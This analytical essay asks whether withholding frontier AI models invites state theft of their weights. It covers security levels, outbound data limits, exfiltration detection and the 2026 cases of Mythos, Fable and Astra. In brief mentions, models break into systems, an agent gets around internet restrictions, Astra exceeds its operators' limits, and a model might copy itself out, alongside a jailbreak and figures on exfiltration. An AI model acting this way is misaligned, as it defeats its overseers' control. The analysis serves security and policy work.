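RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, the developer's own use, a public API, and a copy that another organisation runs on its own premises. Withholding the model removes only the last two. The table separates access to the weights, which a thief could copy whole, from access to the outputs, which would allow only distillation.

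| Who or what | Contact with | Public service | Restricted release | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres serving customers | Weights | Many | Few | None |
| Cloud partners | Weights, if they host the model | Often several | Perhaps one or two | Only if the developer rents its own computers |
| Customers | Outputs | Anyone who pays | Partners' staff | None |
| Government users | Outputs, sometimes from a separate copy | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
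| Outside evaluators | Outputs | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Contractors who help with training | Outputs | Yes | Yes | Often |
| The developer's staff | Outputs, and for some the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training and research computers | Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backups and saved versions | Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A public model reaches its users through many organisations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways to use Claude Opus 4.6, including Anthropic's own services and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The company also supplies a government version that refuses fewer requests, on Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret work. Users there need a security clearance, and Anthropic does not monitor what they do.

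A restricted release reduces the number of customers, but the developer still needs machines that answer requests from outside. If the developer withholds the model, it doesn't need those machines and doesn't have to send data to outsiders.

Outside evaluators may still have access to a model that its developer withholds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's set-up that let the models onto the internet. A spy could look for the same kind of mistake, though theft is a different problem from the one in these incidents.

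If contractors help to train a model, transcripts of their chats with it will exist even if the developer later withholds it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors held that many chats with the company's models in the eleven months to April 2026, nearly as many as the exchanges Anthropic counted in Alibaba's distillation campaign. One dishonest contractor would see a tiny share, but anyone who copied a full set of such transcripts would have enough material for distillation on a similar scale.

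Withholding a model also does little to protect the developer's training methods, since its researchers know them whether or not the model is on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways of stealing such methods and propose a separate five-level scale for protecting them. Withholding a model would not have prevented the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of its AI designs, according to The Cipher Brief.

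### Five attackers and five levels

Most discussion of weight security now uses a scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in that class and the classes below it.

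| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights but not copy them, two independent layers of defence |
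| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Confidential computing uses chips that keep data encrypted except inside the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. It was one of the few measures on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed.

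They agreed much less about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. SL4 and SL5 are therefore a compromise between their informed guesses.

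RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Developing the missing measures might take about five years and would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND also judged that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected model from a determined and capable state. For every use except serving customers, its SL5 design keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection. Serving customers would require specialised hardware that nobody had yet developed. Withholding a model removes the one use for which RAND had no ready design, which is the best technical argument that withholding makes theft harder.

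Withholding a model could backfire by making it a higher priority for a rival state. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 class-four operations a year, but only a handful of class-five ones. A developer with SL4 protection might therefore be safe enough while its model is one target among many. If the model becomes a top priority, the rival could use one of its few class-five operations on it, and SL4 protection would no longer be enough, even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

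### What developers claim

Anthropic calls its stronger set of protections ASL-3, a company label separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* described more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

By February 2026, according to its *Risk Report*, Anthropic had designed its protections to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Staff devices run only approved software, and privileged users have to log in again every hour. The company does not claim to stop state attackers with capabilities such as new chains of zero-days, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it. It says stopping either group would take "security investments beyond what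 we've currently achieved".

RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, so Anthropic, by its own description, seems to have been somewhat short of SL3 and well short of SL4. An outside assessment from July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly states that no company was meeting SL3.

Developers have been cautious about promising stronger security. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now makes some measures, including a RAND security level, depend on whether competitors adopt them too, because it fears falling behind. That worry is reasonable for a company whose product is similar to its competitors', but it is a weaker excuse for a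 developer that is the only holder of a dangerous model, since a thief can't steal the model from anyone else.

Some of the changes came after the models became better at hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later assessment, finds that concern about cyber capabilities led to more changes than any other subject, including changes in the appendix on weight security. OpenAI likewise promised stronger weight security when it warned about Astra.

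The most ambitious plan is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims to ensure that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

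Reaching SL5 would take that long because the developer first needs special buildings and chips. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and their makers do not claim to protect them against physical attack. A developer that withholds a model in 2026 therefore can't give it SL5 protection, however much it spends.

Security for a withheld model may also be harder to fund. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. A government policy to deter state theft and sabotage ranked first, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Gekker and colleagues want public investment in protections that companies can't justify commercially. (Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it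 could profit from some of the recommendations.) A withheld model brings in no sales, so its developer may find these protections even harder to justify, unless the model is valuable inside the company.

### File size as a defence

The weights of a large model take time to send. If a model has *N* parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each takes up *b* bytes, and the connection carries *r* bits a second, the time in seconds is:

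*t* = 8*Nb* / *r*

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it out at one gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, takes about 2.2 hours. A developer can make this take far longer by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights.

| Outbound limit | Data allowed per day | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
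| 1 gigabit a second | 10.8 terabytes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 108 gigabytes | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 1.08 gigabytes | 2.5 years |

Anthropic has used limits on outbound data since 2025. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would build the limit into hardware, where an intruder who takes over the software can't change it. The limit would then work even if nobody noticed the theft. Outbound limits are still controversial. Some of RAND's experts thought they were extremely useful and had almost no side effects, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate work.

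The times in the table are also optimistic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression weakens file size as a defence, and recommends strict upload limits. Those limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. The SL5 draft has developers move large files between sites on encrypted disks, which they then have to guard.

Limits on outgoing data are hardest to apply to a public service, because customers need their answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies serving models often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. The paper proposes a separate, trusted computer that checks whether the model would have produced each answer. In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check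 left room for hidden data in less than 0.5% of the traffic. If a service sends out about a terabyte a day, an intruder could hide less than 5 gigabytes in it daily, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

By then someone may have published an equally good open-weight model. If the method works on frontier models, which are many times larger than the ones Rinberg and colleagues tested, it could give a public service much of the protection that withholding offers against this kind of theft.

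### Heavy use inside the company

Developers may still use the models they withhold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use Mythos 5 and Model 2, an exploratory version the company never meant to release. They use both for coding and for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect such internal use to become normal. They mainly consider a developer that is close to automating AI research and whose best models are worth more inside the company than on sale.

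Heavy use weakens the outbound limit. Suppose that 1,000 employees each need a million tokens of output a day from a withheld model, and that a token takes up about four bytes. The machines then have to send out 4 gigabytes a day. If the developer sets the limit there, one terabyte takes at least 250 days to steal. Now suppose each employee runs a team of agents that produce 50 million tokens a day. The limit has to rise to 200 gigabytes a day, about the same as for a public service, and the minimum falls to five days. (A thief who used the whole allowance would bring everyone's work to a halt, so a discreet theft would take longer.)

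Agents also need access to code, internal documents and often the internet, and each connection gives an intruder another possible way in. More employees need accounts, so there are more people for a foreign service to recruit or deceive. The model could also try to copy itself out of the company, which the SL5 draft counts as a kind of insider threat, and more connections give it more opportunities to do so.

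Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to keep the limit low. The weights would sit in a small isolated zone inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Software in the zone could remove the model's long reasoning from its answers before sending them out. The model could also write only the plan for an experiment and leave weaker models outside the zone to carry it out. These measures would slow research. They might also rule out training one model across several sites, a question the draft leaves open.

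A simpler setup may be enough for a small number of users. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites for running finished models that a developer could build today from proven technology, if it accepts limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. A team that uses a withheld model to look for security flaws could probably work within those limits, but engineers who want the model in their everyday tools could not.

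### When withholding lowers the risk

In an earlier example, withholding a model cut each operation's chance of success from 5% to 2%, so the total risk of theft falls as long as attempts rise by less than about two and a half times. Say that the 3 percentage points removed come from systems that serve customers, and the remaining 2 from staff, suppliers and the training computers. If serving customers accounts for only 1 of the 5 points, a 25% rise in attempts is enough to cancel the gain. (The earlier calculation of a rival's best effort leads to the same rule: defences have to improve by a larger factor than the value of the theft rises.)

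Nobody has published a good estimate of the real shares. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, 18 of which involve human sources, suppliers, physical access, reaching isolated networks, or listening in on equipment. Withholding a model does little to prevent most of these, though the number of methods is a poor guide to how often each one works. A state would also be most likely to use these methods in a top-priority operation, so the 2 points could grow if the rival sends its best teams.

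The developer therefore has to reduce the remaining 2 points as well, and withholding the model lets it do so. If it connects the model to everyone's tools, the 2 points may rise to 3 or 4 and cancel most of the gain. If it confines the model to an isolated site with a few dozen users, it might bring the total down to half a point. Attempts would then have to rise about tenfold before theft became more likely than when the model was on sale.

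## What happened around the models restricted or shelved in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic offered its best hacking model only to selected partners, the US government forced it to withdraw two later models temporarily, and OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned release. If withholding a model draws spies, signs of espionage should appear in these cases. Some reports of foreign access followed, but the most important came from an unnamed source.

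### An online group gets into Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, the programme through which partners used the model to find flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Fortune had already reported the model's existence after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026).

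A small group of outsiders began using the model on the day of the announcement, Bloomberg revealed two weeks later. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members gathered information about unreleased AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used that person's access to guess where the model was. They also used details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps to train AI.

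The evidence for this is fairly good. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The members had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, and they still had access when the story appeared.

The group could send the model requests and read its answers, but it had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access. A state with the same access could have used the model for hacking until Anthropic noticed, or saved its answers for distillation.

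David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence of this, but pointed out that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. An intelligence service could certainly do what the Discord group did, and it would not reveal its access to a journalist. The number of possible entry points has also grown. Anthropic started with 12 launch partners (including itself) and more than 40 other organisations, and on 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries.

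### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but its safeguards send risky requests to an older model (Stimson Center, *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, 2026).

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The order would also have barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

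Amazon had set off the dispute. Its researchers had used a series of prompts to get around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and obtain restricted information about cyberattacks, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told senior officials, according to press reports that Nolan collects in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

On 13 June the news site Semafor published *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), in which one unnamed person said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access, or how the White House knew. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published his own account the same day and attributed the order to the jailbreak.

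| Claim | Who made it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A China-linked group had accessed Mythos | One unnamed person, to Semafor | Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks |
| Users could get around Fable's safeguards | Sacks, by name | Anthropic called it a "narrow potential jailbreak" |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Sacks, by name | Anthropic said the finding did not justify a recall |
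| Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a security threat | An unnamed person familiar with Anthropic, to Fortune | White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate |

Semafor's claim changed as other outlets repeated it. Nolan writes that the suspected group had used the jailbreak Amazon found, which Semafor's article does not say. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) specifies Mythos 5, while Semafor's source referred only to Mythos. If the group jailbroke Fable, it misused a product that anyone outside the banned regions could buy. The report is evidence about a restricted model only if the group used Mythos itself, which would mean it got past the partner list, perhaps through a vendor as the Discord group had done. Even then, the report concerns access to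 the model, not a copy of its weights.

The shutdown was temporary. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June legal briefing whose title says that the Commerce Department had authorised release to "specific trusted partners", and Fable was on general sale again by September. The suspicion about a Chinese group still rests on a single unnamed source.

### How excluded countries reacted

In mid-September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability and described the dangers to China's critical infrastructure, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

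The top risk on Chen's list of six, ahead of hacking, was the threat to China's political system from people who use AI to spread rumours and stir up hostility. He also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good".

Chen heads a service that might try to steal Mythos. His article shows that he knows of the model and considers it dangerous, but not that he has ordered anyone to obtain it. He had political reasons to write as he did, since the regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework the next day. Naming Mythos revealed nothing about his service's priorities, because the model had been in the news for five months.

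The June directive also cut off businesses and governments in countries allied with the United States, without warning. Politicians responded by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that their own countries control. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. The Stimson Center thinks some countries may choose Chinese AI instead.

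These statements prove little about secret intentions, since nobody would announce a plan to spy, but they do show that a country can respond to losing access in other ways. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, keep open-weight models as a fallback, and share computing capacity with their neighbours. They think only a handful of states could realistically train models at the leaders' pace. China can train its own models but is less likely to get guaranteed access from Washington, so it may find theft more attractive than France does.

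### What exclusion may cost

A state has more reason to steal a model if its own companies suffer without it. The best available evidence on this is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a November study of Project Glasswing by an economist at Queen Mary University of London.

Thomas Mosk compared how many software flaws companies disclosed before and after the launch. The companies with access were the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. His main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded from access throughout. His data covered 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all from an international system that gives each flaw a standard identifier.

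In simplified form, the effect of access is a ratio of two growth rates:

(*G*₁ / *G*₀) / (*C*₁ / *C*₀)

*G*₀ and *G*₁ are the Glasswing firms' monthly disclosures before and after the launch, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the Chinese firms'. In an invented example, if the Glasswing firms' disclosures tripled while the Chinese firms' rose by 20%, the ratio would be 2.5. Dividing by the Chinese growth removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The method assumes that without Glasswing the two groups would have grown at the same rate.

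Mosk estimates that access more than doubled disclosures, adding about 36 flaws per firm per month. The firms disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws.

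Chinese firms also disclosed more of their own flaws after the launch, so exclusion did not leave them worse off than before, but they missed an improvement that their competitors got. Mosk's data include 4,577 recorded flaws in Chinese products in the 27 months before April 2026, or about 170 a month. As a rough estimate, if access had doubled that rate, Chinese firms could together have found and fixed at least another 170 a month.

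Chinese companies probably also benefited somewhat from Glasswing, since those that run Microsoft or Cisco products can install the same fixes as anyone else. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. More of these outside researchers are also credited with finding flaws in Chinese products, though the study does not show how much of that increase came from researchers Glasswing had displaced.

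The comparison has several weaknesses. Anthropic chose its partners, which are among the world's largest software makers and may respond to any new tool differently than Chinese firms do. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. Mosk found no change in these rules around the launch, and he found no effect when he repeated the analysis with a launch date one year earlier. But he counts only the flaws that companies disclosed, not those that remain, and cannot tell whether users installed the fixes. Chinese firms also had their own AI tools, so his estimate measures the advantage of Mythos over those tools.

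That advantage has been shrinking. In July, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on AISI's simulated company network. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, while Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show a real difference between the models. The gap was clearer on a test of building working attacks from known flaws, where Kimi K3 scored 32% and Mythos Preview 57%. A Chinese official deciding in April whether to steal Mythos would have had to consider that a free domestic model might do part of the same job by summer.

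### OpenAI's shelved model and the hidden recorder

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for a different reason. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits its operators had set, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

Based on the argument about withheld models, we should expect only a modest increase in spying here. OpenAI had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, so a rival could learn from that model instead, although it refuses advanced hacking requests. A model that goes beyond its instructions would also be risky to use in a secret operation.

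OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work, which gave other governments a reason to find out whether they had stopped. OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks. By 25 September it had also promised to pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

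An alleged case of spying came to light within days of OpenAI's second announcement. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineering lead at the company, of hiding a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, he allegedly installed it around 28 September, and someone found it two days later. A security-camera picture's caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 5 October, so he may have planted a device more than once, or one of the dates is wrong. The FBI arrested him on 8 or 9 October, and he has pleaded not guilty.

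A recording from that room could have revealed to a foreign government whether the pause was real and what research was planned, but not model weights. But the dates make a link to the September pause or to GPT-6.1 Astra less likely. Prosecutors say they found recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. If so, Alfozan was already recording before OpenAI announced that pause and before the press reported that it had shelved the model. The dates do not rule out a link to the earlier pause, which OpenAI announced in August.

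It is also uncertain whether any government was involved. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government, and that a member of the Saudi military paid for his family's flight a few days after his arrest, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). But in November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They have charged him only with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

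On 24 November Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond and said there was no "spy story" for now. The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. His trial is due to start on 20 January. Prosecutors also say his computer held trade-secret material, so he could still face more charges. As in the case of Linwei Ding at Google, an employee may have taken secrets for himself, for a government, or in the hope of interesting a government in them later.

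### Warnings and new bodies in the autumn

On 2 December The New York Times reported that foreign spies were targeting leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The newspaper drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. It named China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as sources of the threat. It attributed the increase to the AI boom of the past half-decade, which began long before Anthropic restricted Mythos.

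Developers had prepared for spies before Alfozan's arrest. OpenAI teaches its staff to wipe whiteboards, hide company logos in public and be wary of strangers who ask about their work at the playground, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Such training shows that the companies fear espionage, but it would be sensible even for a company that sold every model it made.

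The US government reorganised its response at about the same time. It disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce Departments had set up to combat technology theft, IANS reports. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its AI cases, including misuse by foreign states. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six functions for the task force, none of which is setting security rules for model weights. Any change in the number of prosecutions in 2027 may reflect the reorganisation as much as a change in spying.

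The most prominent spying allegation of the autumn involved the chipmaker Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in November after he admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a business associate whom American officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation unsubstantiated, and Jensen Huang has told congressional leaders that he does not believe she was a spy. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at Britain's MI6, says nobody has offered solid evidence either way, according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*.

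Inkster thinks Jensen Huang would have been a target anyway because he could influence American policy on chip exports to China. If so, an intelligence service whose country is denied a technology can try to get the restriction lifted. It could do the same with a withheld model, where a source who persuaded the developer or its government to widen the list of partners might be more useful than one who tried to smuggle out terabytes of data.

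Other reports involved neither a withheld model nor its developer. In September the British security service MI5 warned that a Chinese institute was funding AI research at British universities and passing the results to Chinese intelligence. In October the FBI said it had seized tools that Chinese state-linked hackers used against targets including an American power company, airports and Taiwanese universities.

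### The record against the five claims

The argument's first two claims fit these events reasonably well. China knew about Mythos from the start because Anthropic announced it. Chen's article shows that his ministry takes Mythos seriously, and the Glasswing study gives China a defensive reason to want the model.

The third claim, that there is no legitimate way to access the model, is true of Mythos but leaves out how much hackers could do with ordinary products. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked Claude into doing most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. A year later the company described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. When a developer restricts its best hacking model, groups like these directly lose a potential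 tool, but they can keep using older models as long as they can get accounts.

The Discord group showed that outsiders could reach a restricted model through a contractor. This is little evidence that they could steal the weights, which may be stored on systems that contractors can't reach. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights.

If the fifth claim is right, rivals directed more effort at Anthropic after April than before, and the increase was larger than at comparable developers. No published data allow that comparison. The New York Times describes a general rise across the industry, and the only arrest was at OpenAI. The best-documented Chinese effort went into distilling models on general sale, which US agencies warned about in September, as Townsend reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). But distillation produces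 millions of requests that a developer can count, so it would dominate the public record even if intelligence services were working hard to steal weights.

Eight months is also a short time to detect a careful theft. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding about 22 months after he began copying Google's files, although he was not a skilled spy. With the same delay, a theft that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would become public in about February 2028.

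## Is it the withholding or the capability that draws espionage?

Developers withhold models that they think are unusually capable, and a rival state would want such a model whether or not it was withheld. If spying on a developer increases after it withholds a model, either the withholding or the capability could be the reason. To separate the two, an analyst has to estimate how hard the same state would have tried to steal the same model if the developer had offered it for sale.

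### The same model, on sale or withheld

Let *E*₀ be the effort a state puts into stealing a developer's previous model, which is on sale. Let *E*_W be its effort against a more capable model that the developer withholds, and *E*_R the effort it would have made if the developer had sold that model. The increase in spying is:

*E*_W − *E*₀ = (*E*_R − *E*₀) + (*E*_W − *E*_R)

Capability accounts for *E*_R − *E*₀, and withholding for *E*_W − *E*_R. Suppose the previous model drew 10 units of effort (*E*₀) and the new, withheld model draws 32 (*E*_W), but would have drawn 25 if the developer had sold it (*E*_R). Capability then accounts for 15 of the 22 extra units, and withholding for 7. Even a developer that knew the 10 and the 32 could not observe the 25, because it never sold the model.

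"On sale" here means available through a public product or API. If the developer published the weights, nobody would need to steal them. The comparison also depends on what the rival knows. Rivals would soon learn from customers what a model on sale could do, and they would learn much the same from an announcement that a model is too dangerous to release. But a developer that withholds a model without telling anyone might face less spying than one that sells it.

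### Is capability enough?

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that espionage will grow once rival states understand how powerful AI is becoming. He expects AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency, and thinks China might then devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to stealing it. He thought GPT-4 was hardly worth stealing because it was too weak, not because it was on sale. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a forum post, likewise expects states to target AI developers for military advantage and valuable intellectual property.

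Aschenbrenner's argument about training methods does depend on withholding. Developers used to publish most of their methods, so rivals could read them. Now that the leading developers have stopped publishing, he thinks their secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. By his reasoning, withholding has made theft more valuable, although the developers are withholding research rather than a product.

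The best-known account of a state stealing a withheld model is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented American company, OpenBrain, that releases a model called Agent-1 but withholds its successor, Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's research on methods. In February 2027, China's leaders recognise Agent-2's importance and order their spies and hackers to steal it.

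The thieves use an employee's credentials to get into about 25 servers that run copies of Agent-2, and each server sends out about 4% of the file. The theft takes less than two hours. A monitoring system detects the unusual traffic, but too late to stop it. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late and recruited in the wrong places.

The scenario supports the capability explanation more than the withholding one. Chinese agencies are already planning to steal OpenBrain's weights in mid-2026, when Agent-1 is on sale, and their leaders hesitate only because they may get a single chance and a better model may be coming. In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China similarly orders the theft after its spies report what Agent-2 can do. Both scenarios show what people who have studied the question find plausible,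 but neither is evidence of what China would do. The Cipher Brief also describes unreleased models as a greater theft risk than public ones, mainly because they are the most advanced.

Both capability and withholding can draw espionage. Capability determines how much a model is worth to a rival, and withholding limits how much of that worth the rival can get without stealing. Withholding makes a difference if a rival could learn something useful from a model on sale. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which wants penalties for distillation, concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Even if the committee is right, withholding a model would lead an intelligence service to spy more only if the service cared that Chinese companies had lost this source of capabilities.

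### What if spies are already doing all they can?

If an intelligence service is already spying on the leading developers as much as it can, withholding a model cannot increase the total. In the earlier calculation of a rival's best effort, withholding raised effort from 13.9 units to 32.2. If the service can manage only 10 units, it exerts 10 in both cases. If it can manage 20, the increase is about 6 units instead of 18.

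Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed, without giving evidence, that China had already fully penetrated every American AI developer and was downloading their research every night.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) guesses that about 0.5% of the roughly 1,000 people with access to the leading American company's most sensitive research (about five people) were leaking it to China in 2024, a rate he considers roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project. He expects the rate to peak at 1% in 2026, when about 2,000 people have access (about 20 people leaking). He predicts that the rate will then stay about the same in 2027, because China will try much harder but the company will cut access to a few hundred people.

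Dean therefore does not think China had reached its limit, but his figures also show that it would be hard to tell from the number of spies whether it had. Suppose a company has 2,000 privileged employees, 20 of whom are spies, and it reduces access to 200 people. If the share of spies stays at 1%, two remain. An outsider who counted spies would conclude that China had lost interest.

A service at its limit can also change what its sources do. It can order a spy who has spent years reporting on research methods to help steal weights, as happens in *AI 2027*. This increases the danger to the withheld model without adding anyone inside the company. The service can also move hackers from one company to another. A fixed total therefore doesn't protect the developer that withholds a model, although it does mean some other target gets less attention.

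### Where else the effort might go

States could also spy on organizations other than the developer. Approved partners and outside evaluators may be easier to break into, and a weaker developer may have a model that is good enough. In that case, withholding might increase espionage overall without increasing it at the company that withheld the model.

How far espionage can shift to other targets depends on what those targets hold. Most partners and evaluators have no copy of the weights, and another developer is a useful substitute only if its model is nearly as good.

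Comparing companies would give a misleading measure of how withholding affects espionage if intelligence services move effort between targets. Suppose a service spends 10 units of effort on each of two developers. One then withholds a model, and the service moves 5 units from the other to it. The developers now face 15 and 5 units, a difference of 10, but the withholding developer faces only 5 more than before, and total espionage has not changed. If the service instead moves effort to the withholding developer's partners, the comparison would miss the increase.

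### Would restraint reassure a rival?

A rival might spy less on a developer that it thinks has paused training, because it has less reason to fear falling further behind and can use the time to catch up through its own work. But a developer that withholds a model and uses it to speed up research, as OpenBrain does, gives a rival more to fear than if it sold the same model and did not use it for research.

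A pause in training mainly removes the later models that a rival might have wanted to steal, and has less effect on the value of the existing one. If the rival is six months behind and needs four months to prepare a theft, it will have the model two months earlier by stealing it than by building its own, whether or not the developer keeps training. The difference may be larger if the rival cannot distil the withheld model, because catching up would then take longer. A pause could even bring a theft forward, because an intelligence service that expects only one chance no longer has a reason to wait for a better model.

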